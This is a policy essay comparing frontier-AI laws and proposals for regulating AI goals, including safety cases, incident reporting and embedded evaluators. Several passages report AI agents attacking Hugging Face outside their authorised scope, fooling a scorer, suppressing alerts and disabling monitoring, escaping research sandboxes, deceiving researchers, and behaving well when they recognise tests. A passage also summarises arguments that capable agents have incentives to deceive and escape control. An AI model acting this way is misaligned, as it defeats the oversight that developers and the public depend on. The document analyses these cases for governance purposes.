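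The EU presumes that a model above its computation threshold poses systemic risk. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission can designate a model trained with less computation if it considers the model equally capable. The states' computation threshold is fixed, but they add a second threshold for revenue. Only a *large frontier developer*, a company that with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has to publish a safety plan. A well-funded company with no sales could therefore train the most powerful model in the world without publishing one.

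In the recruiting example, the duties would apply to the company that trained the general-purpose model. The firm that adapted it for recruitment would be a frontier developer under SB 53 only if its own training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

### Tests that developers write for themselves

The Californian law, whose full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires each large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous, how it reduces the risk, and how it uses its risk assessments when deciding whether to release a model. It must also cover models the company uses only internally. When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved.

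SB 53 makes the voluntary promises in a company's framework enforceable, which is valuable, but it does not specify how to test for dangerous capabilities or what level of capability is too dangerous. As long as OpenAI followed its own framework, the law therefore did not prevent it from releasing GPT-6 Astra after rating the model Critical for cybersecurity. A company may also reduce what it has to comply with by weakening its framework, if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

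SB 53 does define the harm that frameworks must address. A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft in a human, without meaningful human oversight
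- evaded the control of its developer or user.

Read literally, this excludes an attack in which a human hacker closely directs a model, since that attack has human oversight. It also excludes information already available in similar form from a source other than a general-purpose model. Legislators have thus written marginal risk into the law, measured against a world without such models, so a developer can't defend a dangerous model by pointing out that a competitor's model gives the same answers.

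New York and Illinois use the same definition. A biased hiring tool could not meet it, no matter how many people it rejected, because lost jobs are neither injuries nor property damage and do not come from a single incident of any of the three kinds.

### Stolen weights and incident reports

Under SB 53, a company's framework must describe how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft. The law does not prohibit a developer from publishing its weights. It also does not require a developer to report every theft, because unauthorised access to a model's weights counts as a *critical safety incident* only if it leads to death or bodily injury. By then the thieves may have had the model for months, and nobody can recover it.

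The EU is stricter on this point. Its AI Act requires developers to adequately secure the model and the equipment that holds it. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which gives them five days to report a serious security breach, including any in which someone copies the weights.

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. In all three states, they have 24 hours to warn the authorities if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The states keep the reports confidential and publish only anonymised summaries.

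The attack on Hugging Face shows how much these definitions leave out. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, and no known damage came near $1 billion. Only one of SB 53's four kinds of incident could plausibly apply: a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The agents did try to fool an automatic scorer, but OpenAI could argue that a scorer is not a safety control and that the agents seldom reasoned about hiding from people. A reporting rule that leaves room for doubt about this case will miss many smaller warnings that a regulator could still act on.

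### Outside audits

*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California will have to depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to discover violations. SB 53 does require large developers to give employees who manage safety risks an anonymous way to report danger, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that these employees can sue over retaliation. But an employee still has to notice the problem and be willing to risk reporting it.

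Illinois is the first state to require an independent audit of frontier developers every year, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The audits begin in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the text of the bill before final passage, gives auditors access to unredacted documents and bars them from having a financial interest in the developer. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result, and it must publish a redacted report within 30 days.

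Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from disclosure to verification. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act, which includes following its own framework. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. New York City's bias audits have almost the opposite weakness, because they measure what a hiring tool does but an employer can ignore the result. In Illinois, the attorney general may penalise a broken promise that an auditor reports, but nobody has to measure the danger independently.

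### The four laws compared

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations, or that the Commission designates | Developers above 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
| Which harms | Large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from weapons, autonomous attacks or crimes, or loss of control | Same as California | Same as California |
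| Main duties | Test the model, reduce its risks, secure it | Publish and follow a framework; publish risk assessments | Same, plus a filing every two years | Same as California, plus a filing with the state |
| Time to report an incident | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Code expects outside evaluators, with exceptions | None required | None required | Every year from 2028 |
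| Power to stop a dangerous model | Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None | None | None |
| Highest penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Mention of discrimination | Yes, in the preamble | None | None in the definitions or duties | None in the definitions or main duties |

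A company with $20 billion in turnover could face a fine of $600 million in the EU but only $1 million for a single violation in California. Even a developer that only just reaches California's revenue threshold earns about $42 million a month, so a $1 million fine might cost it less than a short delay. The state laws therefore rely heavily on the reputational damage and other lawsuits that a published failure might cause.

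The EU is the only one of the four to connect capabilities with discrimination. Its definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights, and the act's preamble lists harmful bias among the risks that powerful models may pose. But the code of practice requires every signatory to examine only four specific risks: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Signatories have to consider bias only as part of a wider search for other systemic risks.

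### Power to stop a release

American states have twice considered banning the release of dangerous models. California's legislature passed such a bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) records New York's original RAISE Act as enacted in December 2025. That version prohibited releases that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act* (2025).

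New York replaced that text before it took effect, and the current version, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the prohibition. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* adds that the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A large developer must still file a statement to operate a frontier model in New York, but this is a registration requirement covering matters such as its owners, address and contact details, and the developer can meet it even if the model is dangerous.

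Proposals in Congress would go further than state laws. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) in the House in the summer of 2026. It would require safety assessments, independent audits and incident reports from developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The power over internal use matters because the main model in the Hugging Face attack was an internal one that OpenAI had not released.

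A bipartisan group of senators has been drafting a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*, relays an account from unnamed aides and others close to the talks. By that account, the bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have.

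Anthropic has privately given members of Congress a draft bill of its own. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model escaping its developer's control. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington, D.C.

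As Baker Botts summarizes them, these tests specify an amount of harm but not a probability. Suppose government testers conclude that a model has a 2% chance of contributing to a $10 billion cyberattack within a year. The possible damage is ten times the $1 billion limit, but the expected damage is $200 million, a fifth of the limit. Judges could disagree about whether this is a foreseeable risk of more than $1 billion or speculation. The same evidence might satisfy the commerce secretary under the FRONTIER Act, who would not have to convince a judge first.

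Review by a judge protects companies from an administration that wants to punish a critic or help a competitor, and a government that can switch off AI models at will has a dangerous power. But a hearing takes time, and a ruling that comes a week after a developer publishes a model's weights is useless. A short emergency order that lapses unless a judge confirms it would deal with both problems better than either proposal does. Anthropic would have to obey the law it drafted, so it has an interest in making the government's task difficult, though it also proposes evaluators and duties that, among the states, only Illinois comes close to requiring.

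### What would happen to state laws

The original FRONTIER Act would have given companies a single set of national rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Section 9(b) would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. On November 19, 2026, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that replaces this with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum and states could keep stricter rules. She has not released the full text.

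*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the revision would also add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build better AI systems. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by December 1, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both chambers in the new Congress, but President Trump can veto the bills they pass.

Technology companies object that a federal floor leaves them with different rules in every state. So far the differences are modest, because the three states copied most of their definitions from one another. The state laws also let a developer meet their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has approved. The stronger reason for a floor is that nobody yet knows which duties work. If Illinois's audits uncover problems that California's disclosures missed,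 Congress will learn something it could not have learned under a single national rule in 2026.

### The case for regulating uses

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue that laws should generally regulate what people do with AI rather than the models themselves. They do not deny that models can be dangerous, but they object that legislators are reusing regulatory tools designed for an earlier generation of AI.

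Auditing works well for a program that scores CVs because the auditor knows what it is meant to predict and what kind of input it will receive, and a second auditor can check the result by running the same applications. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure it against, so testers use broad benchmarks, which are often unlike real work. Customers can then change how the model behaves through their prompts and retraining. SB 1047 would have required developers to judge before release whether a model could cause critical harm. Wang and colleagues say no one can judge this properly without knowing who will use the model and how.

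This objection is powerful against auditing a general-purpose model for bias, because the model's bias depends so much on the prompt. It is weaker against tests for dangerous capabilities. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown an ability that some customer could use, whatever other customers do with the model. The objection still applies to estimates of how much harm would follow. High scores on written biology tests, for instance, did not mean that novices with AI succeeded in the laboratory.

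Wang and colleagues also argue that compute is a poor proxy for harm. A compute threshold misses harmful systems that need little computation, such as bots that spread misinformation, and may cover harmless ones that need a lot, such as climate models. It encourages companies to design systems to avoid it. Similarly, when the EU regulated crops altered by one genetic technique, seed producers switched to causing random mutations with chemicals and radiation, a method that may be no safer.

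The climate example does not apply to the state laws, because they cover only models that are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A threshold also does not have to measure danger if it is used only to decide who must run tests. Nearly every company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations can afford to run them.

The greater difficulty is that the threshold is meant to track the most advanced models, but the level of ability that makes a model dangerous does not change as they advance. If developers halve the computation needed for a given ability every year, an ability that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ in two years and fall below the threshold after that. It will be just as useful to an attacker. From 2027 California will review its definitions each year, but the review is meant to keep them fixed on models "at the frontier", so it is likely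 to raise the threshold when it should perhaps fall. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and need another law.

### Three conditions for regulating the model

Wang and colleagues accept rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, under three conditions:

1. Rules that apply whatever the technology are demonstrably impractical.
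2. The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
3. The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

The first condition depends largely on whether a regulator can reach someone between the developer and the victim. In hiring, that person is the employer, so Colorado can regulate the employer's use of AI. Wang and colleagues suggest tracing the whole *risk chain*, the steps from a harmful idea to actual harm, to find the points where the law can interrupt it.

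Governments can intervene at several points to prevent a biological attack, because an attacker needs materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as information. They can require suppliers to screen orders for dangerous genetic material, license researchers who handle dangerous germs, and enforce security in laboratories. These controls work whether the attacker learned the method from an AI model or a textbook. They would fail if someone used AI to find a way to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls, or to replace several difficult steps with one.

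Biological risk therefore meets the first condition only in part. On the second, the harm would clearly be severe, but there is little evidence that AI adds much to the risk. The trial by Hong and colleagues found no clear benefit for novices using 2025 models, though it could have missed a moderate one. The third condition depends largely on the rule. Requiring a few rich companies to test their models and report the results would cost little and produce the missing evidence. Current evidence does not justify removing biological knowledge from every model, which would heavily burden medical research.

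Cyberattacks fit the first condition better. Hacking is already a crime almost everywhere, but attackers are often anonymous or in countries that won't prosecute them, and they don't need to buy anything from a supplier who could check on them. Governments can make hospitals and power companies improve their defences, and they should, because this helps against every attacker. But securing them all would take years, and models have improved within months.

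The second condition is also easier to meet. Models have completed simulated attacks from start to finish, and agents have broken into real companies. The severity is still a forecast, because the simulations had no human defenders and no AI cyberattack has yet caused a disaster on the scale the American laws describe. But far more evidence supports this forecast than the one for biology.

It is harder for a ban to meet the third condition in cyber than in biology, because cyber defenders need the same capabilities as attackers. Rules that delay general access while vetted defenders repair their software keep much of the benefit, but only as long as the developer keeps the model's weights secure.

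## Rules on the goals an AI system may pursue

Inspectors cannot determine an AI recruiting agent's goal by examining its internals. Legislators who want to control goals therefore have to regulate something observable, such as what a company sells, how it trains a model, what it publishes, or what its agents do.

The right rule depends on whether a person set the system's goal or the system learned it in training. A person's instruction to mislead applicants probably survives in a prompt or an email, where an inspector can find it, but a goal learned in training has no such instruction behind it.

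### Bans on purposes

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned a short list of practices outright. One ban covers AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Another covers *social scoring*, which means rating people on their behaviour or personality over time and then treating them badly in an unrelated setting, or out of proportion to what they did. The highest fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is more.

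Social scoring is the easier of the two to police. Suppose a city council scores residents on unpaid parking fines and late library books, then moves those with low scores down the waiting list for housing. Officials have to choose that purpose, buy the software, collect the data and connect the scores to the list. Each step leaves documents, and an inspector who finds them can establish what the system is for with little need to examine the software.

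The recruiting agent is a harder case. It deceives applicants, and some take jobs they would have refused, but a court would still have to decide whether the harm is significant. The harm probably is significant for someone who moved to another city for the job, and may not be for someone who resigned after a week. The employer could not escape the ban by showing that it did not intend the agent to lie, because the ban covers techniques that have either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour.

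The EU's ban can therefore apply to an aim that training produced, but only by prohibiting people and companies from selling, supplying or using such a system. Fining a company can make it drop an aim it chose, but does not help it find or remove one that training produced unintentionally.

The act also exempts most research and testing before a system goes on the market, the stage at which the agents that attacked Hugging Face were working. Even without that exemption, a ban on purposes would have had little to prohibit, because OpenAI had told those agents to use only the weakness it specified.

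### A ban on long-term planning agents

Governments could instead stop developers from building the systems most likely to acquire dangerous aims. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for *long-term planning agents*, which choose between plans according to how well each is expected to serve a goal over a long period.

Cohen and colleagues start with an agent that developers train using rewards. The agent gets more reward by doing its work well, but if it is capable enough, it could get even more by taking control of whatever issues the rewards and stopping people from interfering. It therefore has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control. Cohen and colleagues think long-term planning agents in general have the same incentive, whether or not they were trained with rewards.

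Cohen and colleagues also think that tests are unlikely to reveal the danger. A capable agent with this incentive would have reason to behave well until it had a real chance of success. Testers cannot safely give it that chance, and good behaviour without it proves little. They conclude that governments should forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind and should strictly control the resources needed to build them. They would also require developers to report to the authorities.

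A regulator can observe the construction of an AI system much more easily than the system's aim. Training a leading model takes a large data centre, specialised chips and a sizeable staff, so a regulator could learn of a breach from purchases, electricity use or a whistleblower. The ban's scope is difficult to define, because nobody has established how capable is "sufficiently" capable, or how long is "long-term". The attack on Hugging Face took a few days, and the agents' task rewarded nothing beyond the end of the test, so a ban limited to long-term planning might not have covered them.

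A developer may also never build a planner itself, but train a general-purpose model and leave customers to connect it to software that keeps it working towards a goal. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) describes agents that may go on learning after release. One part of the system works out a plan, and the developer or the system then retrains another part to do similar tasks without planning. Because training continues while such an agent is in use, there is no single point at which an inspector could check the finished system.

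Critics can fairly object that a ban would block useful products, since planning is much of what customers pay for. An employer with two hundred vacancies, for example, wants an agent that can work for months to fill them. Cohen and colleagues have the partial answer that a recruiting agent of modest ability would stay legal. But the agents most valuable in medicine or engineering are also the most likely to be banned.

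*AI Agents Should be Regulated* proposes a milder rule, under which an agent's duties would depend on how far it operates without people. How much work this creates depends on where the rule requires a person to step in. If the recruiting agent writes 5,000 messages a month and a manager spends two minutes approving each, the checks take 167 hours a month, roughly one full-time job. Approving a weekly plan would take perhaps an hour, but the manager would not see the lie about night shifts. For now, the reporting duty in Cohen and colleagues' proposal is easier to defend than the ban, because it imposes little burden and regulators would need the information to set a sensible limit later.

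### Agents that must obey the law

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes letting companies build capable AI agents only if they design them to obey human laws. It defines an AI agent as a system that does computer-based tasks as competently as a human expert. People already use computers to commit crimes, so an agent that competent could commit them too. If an employer told a law-following agent to hack into a rival's database and copy it, the agent would refuse, because hacking is illegal whoever orders it.

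This proposal avoids much of the argument about which goals are acceptable, because legislatures and courts have already settled many such questions in public and an agent's developer would not have to settle them again. Breaches would come to light as they do now, through victims, records and investigations, and testers could look for them in advance by ordering the agent to do something illegal.

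The legal duty would fall on the agent itself. In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Hernandez Delgado (2025) describes the proposal's central innovation as allowing an agent to bear duties without becoming a legal person with a full set of rights. She looks for precedents in Spanish law, which recognises entities without legal personality. For example, an inheritance that no heir has yet accepted can owe tax. However, an inheritance contains money to pay the tax, whereas an agent owns nothing and is not deterred by a fine, so the duty would achieve little unless a company were also held responsible for the breach.

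Someone would have to choose which laws an AI must follow, because *Law Following AI 1*, an earlier online essay on the idea, requires obedience only to "some defined set of human-originating rules". A commenter objected that if a law is obviously a good idea, an AI that follows human preferences will obey it anyway. This would be right if the AI followed everyone's preferences, but a commercial agent mostly follows its operator's, and an operator who wants a rival's records may prefer that the agent break the law. Legal duties add the most where direct alignment (with the operator's goals) conflicts with social alignment (with society's interests).

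Some laws are easier to build into an AI agent than others. "Do not enter a computer system without permission" is fairly clear, while the meaning of "take reasonable care" depends on what a court later decides. An agent recruiting in Brazil for a French company may face conflicting rules, and an agent that refused whenever it was unsure would be useless. Many bad aims are also lawful. For example, if a country lets employers hide night shifts from job applicants, a law-following agent could hide them too.

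The most serious weakness of law-following AI is that training has to make the systems obey. OpenAI's agents often noted that Hugging Face was out of bounds and then attacked it. Knowing the rule did not stop them, and there is no obvious reason why knowing a statute would have. O'Keefe and colleagues call their account "only a first step". In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), 32 contributors still describe the technology only as "plausibly desirable".

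A narrow requirement may still be worth having. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that before entrusting AI agents with state power, governments should verify that the agents obey the law even when ordered to break it. A government can impose this requirement through its own purchasing, without regulating anyone else. An agent that collects taxes or issues permits also works within a fairly small body of law, so testers can cover it well.

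### Publishing what a model should do

Developers already write down how they want their models to behave, as OpenAI does in its Model Spec and Anthropic in its constitution. Both documents explain, among other things, whose instructions the model should follow when a customer's wishes conflict with the company's rules. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice are expected to give regulators a similar description of each model.

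A law could require every large developer to publish such a document and train its models to follow it. Anyone could then spot a breach by comparing the model's behaviour with the document. If a developer had promised that its models would never deceive people on a customer's behalf, a new employee who found the night-shift rota could cite that promise. Without a published standard, the recruiting company could claim that its agent was working as intended.

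However, the document describes what a company aims for in training, and the resulting system may differ even when the company acts in good faith. Punishing every mismatch would encourage companies to promise as little as possible, but the document would be worthless if no mismatch were ever punished. A sensible compromise would be to penalise a developer that knew of a serious mismatch and hid it.

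Existing law may already do some of this. When California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, its complaint treated the company's public assurances as promises that customers relied on. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of unfair or fraudulent business practices and of creating a public nuisance. The court has to decide whether OpenAI took enough care and told the truth about it, and can do so without deciding what the agents were trying to achieve.

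### Making developers argue that training is safe

Under most of the rules so far, a regulator has to find something wrong. A *safety case* reverses this by making the company present a structured argument, with evidence, that its plans are safe enough. Britain introduced the requirement for offshore oil platforms after an explosion on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. An operator there has to satisfy the regulator before it starts work.

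For AI, the argument could cover a training run as well as a finished product. A plan that OpenAI agreed with Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, shows what one might contain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

- training did not reward the model for subverting its developer
- strong tests do not draw out subversion
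- models have not attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

Subversion here means secretly working against the developer's intentions. The last claim matters most, because a model that hides well could make the middle two look true when they are false.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that training has produced a subversive model, and its monitors caught 90% of the misbehaviour that testers staged. If the monitors would catch real subversion at the same rate, the chance of undetected subversion is 1%. But a model that got through training and testing unnoticed is probably better than average at hiding. If the monitors would miss half of such models, the chance rises to 5%. The safety case would contain the same evidence either way, so a regulator would need a good reason to believe the lower figure.

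There are already reasons to doubt monitoring. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) relays two points from the state's complaint. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing both facts, but they weaken any safety case that relies on monitoring the model.

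The value of a safety case also depends on who reviews it. A company's own staff can write a persuasive argument for a run they want to start, and few governments employ people who could refute it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outsiders test each of the developer's claims and publish the result. That would work better than a general invitation to inspect the company, because outsiders can show that a specific claim is false.

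### Reporting lost control

A duty to report incidents regulates what a company does after an agent has exceeded its authority. The state laws on frontier models already require companies to report incidents, but their definitions may not cover even the attack on Hugging Face. A rule aimed at goals would need a lower threshold. It could cover any case in which an agent knowingly went beyond its authorised task or evaded monitoring, even if it caused no damage.

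The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI's spokesman told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has found. If other laboratories have had similar incidents, the public knows even less about them.

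Companies can only report the incidents they notice. The California Attorney General points out that, by OpenAI's own account, OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reported totals can also mislead. Suppose one developer has 200 incidents a year and detects 40% of them, so it reports 80, while another has 400 and detects 10%, so it reports 40. The developer with more incidents then looks twice as safe. Regulators should therefore penalise late or missing reports, and ask questions about a high count before treating it as misconduct.

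### A cancelled release and an eleven-day pause

No American law sets a standard for an AI system's goals, but in September 2026 OpenAI withheld a model largely because of how it behaved. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company cancelled an October launch after internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers, and took actions beyond its assigned tasks. The model would otherwise have been a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

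This shows that a developer can act on evidence about a model's behaviour without first establishing the model's goals. It also shows how much depends on the developer, since OpenAI chose the tests and decided how much unreliability to accept. Seven weeks after the report, it released GPT-6.2 Astra, whose good behaviour in tests is harder to trust because the model more often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

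OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models that September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the company then set teams of agents to break out of its own research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software that OpenAI used, moved between machines, reached the live internet, and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its restrictions and resumed training on October 1.

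The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the restart only on October 23. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research had published weaknesses they had found in a pilot review, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its working safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

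Nearly all the repairs that OpenAI described changed the agents' surroundings. They make an escape less likely and were probably the quickest way to protect other companies, but they are not evidence that the next training run will produce agents with better aims. A law could have set a condition for restarting, such as a safety case that covers what training rewards, and required an outsider to judge whether OpenAI had met it. Instead, the company decided when to stop, what to repair and when to resume.

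### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with the kind of access employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why this matters for goals: outsiders used to test mainly the finished model, shortly before release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from much earlier in development, so no test of a finished model could have caught them.

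Negotiations over the details were difficult. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites unnamed people who said that, on October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports.

On October 15, Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16 with four evaluators, whose terms differ.

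| Evaluator | Company | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No access to customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| SecureBio | Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developer | OpenAI selects the staff it may speak to |
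| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the largest training run of its kind, and monitoring | Narrower than METR's own proposal |
| Transluce | OpenAI | How well OpenAI's tests capture deception and reward hacking | Six weeks; OpenAI approves models, documents and researchers in advance |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

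In August, METR's investigators could not study how training had produced the agents' behaviour. METR's work at OpenAI could now answer that question. This time, METR may sample successive versions of a model during a single training run and read the records of its attempts at tasks, so it could see roughly when a bad behaviour appeared and what the training was rewarding at that point.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but calls the terms a retreat. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI controls much of what the evaluators may investigate. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. The safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that none of the evaluators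 can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, colleagues who notice something worrying now have a reason to keep quiet. Under its agreement, Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

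Embedded evaluators are the best available answer to the objection that rules on goals cannot be verified. Nobody can certify that a model has no bad aims, but an evaluator can check what a training run rewarded, whether the monitors covered every agent, and whether managers stopped when their own rules required it. Restaurant inspectors likewise check refrigerators, though they cannot guarantee that no meal will ever make anyone ill. These checks on AI companies need the access that Anthropic has given METR, which a company can currently withdraw. A law could set minimum terms for access and stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

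### Whose values the rules would enforce

People who distrust governments worry that a state with the power to decide which aims an AI system may pursue could use that power to make millions of systems favour its own policies. This fear is realistic, because President Trump's order on ideological neutrality already covers the models that federal agencies buy, and his opponents would draw up a different list of biases.

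The danger varies greatly between the proposals. A duty to publish a specification leaves the choice of values to the developer. A safety case about subversion concerns whether people can still correct a model, whatever its opinions. The EU's ban on manipulation covers a specific harm, and a company can contest a fine in court. A general power to approve a model's values would be much more dangerous, and none of these proposals requires such a power.

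AI systems would still reflect values if governments did not regulate their goals. A handful of companies would choose those values, with no public vote or right of appeal. That may be tolerable for tone or taste, where customers can switch to another product, but a job applicant cannot choose which AI agent an employer uses to interview her.

Law-following agents could restrain a government or strengthen it. An agent that refused unlawful orders would make it harder for an official to spy on opponents illegally. But if the legislature made the spying legal, the same agent would carry it out without the reluctance that has sometimes led human officials to delay, leak or resign. This is a good argument for a short list of laws that agents must never break, such as those against hacking, fraud and violence. It is also an argument against ever requiring an agent to carry out every lawful order.

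## Where the three concerns overlap

Existing laws mostly treat bias, unacceptable goals and dangerous capabilities as separate problems. That would be a mistake if all three had the same cause, or if a rule against one reliably dealt with the others.

### Bias as a goal problem

The recruiting agent learned from managers' past choices to reject older applicants, and it learned to lie about night shifts because training rewarded it for filling vacancies. The developer wanted capable and willing employees, but in both cases training used a stand-in for that goal. One can therefore see bias as a kind of misaligned goal, which developers should prevent in the same way as deception, by rewarding what they actually want.

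This view explains why a program finds proxies for age after its developer deletes the ages, because the program is still scored on how well it agrees with the managers. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since the program would only learn the prejudice more accurately from a larger sample of prejudiced decisions.

Bias can also come from faulty generalisation, as some bad goals do. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes an experiment in which finished models were fine-tuned, or given extra training, on answers that were each appropriate in their own context. The models failed tests of gender equality 0.6–3.4% of the time before fine-tuning and 29.2–51.1% afterwards. Privacy failures rose from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. The models had carried behaviour that was right in one setting into another where it was wrong. Because the tests matched the training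 data, these rates don't predict failures in ordinary use. A developer who inspected every training example would still have found nothing to remove. Developers who retrain a model to fix one fault should test it again for others.

Some bias has little to do with goals, however. If a telephone interviewing system mishears certain accents, it has the right goal but lacks an ability, and the developer should train it on more recordings of those accents. A CV-scoring program that rejects older people doesn't necessarily have that goal either. If its developer removed every detail that reveals age, the program would score applicants without that information, whereas an agent whose goal was to exclude older people would look up their ages online.

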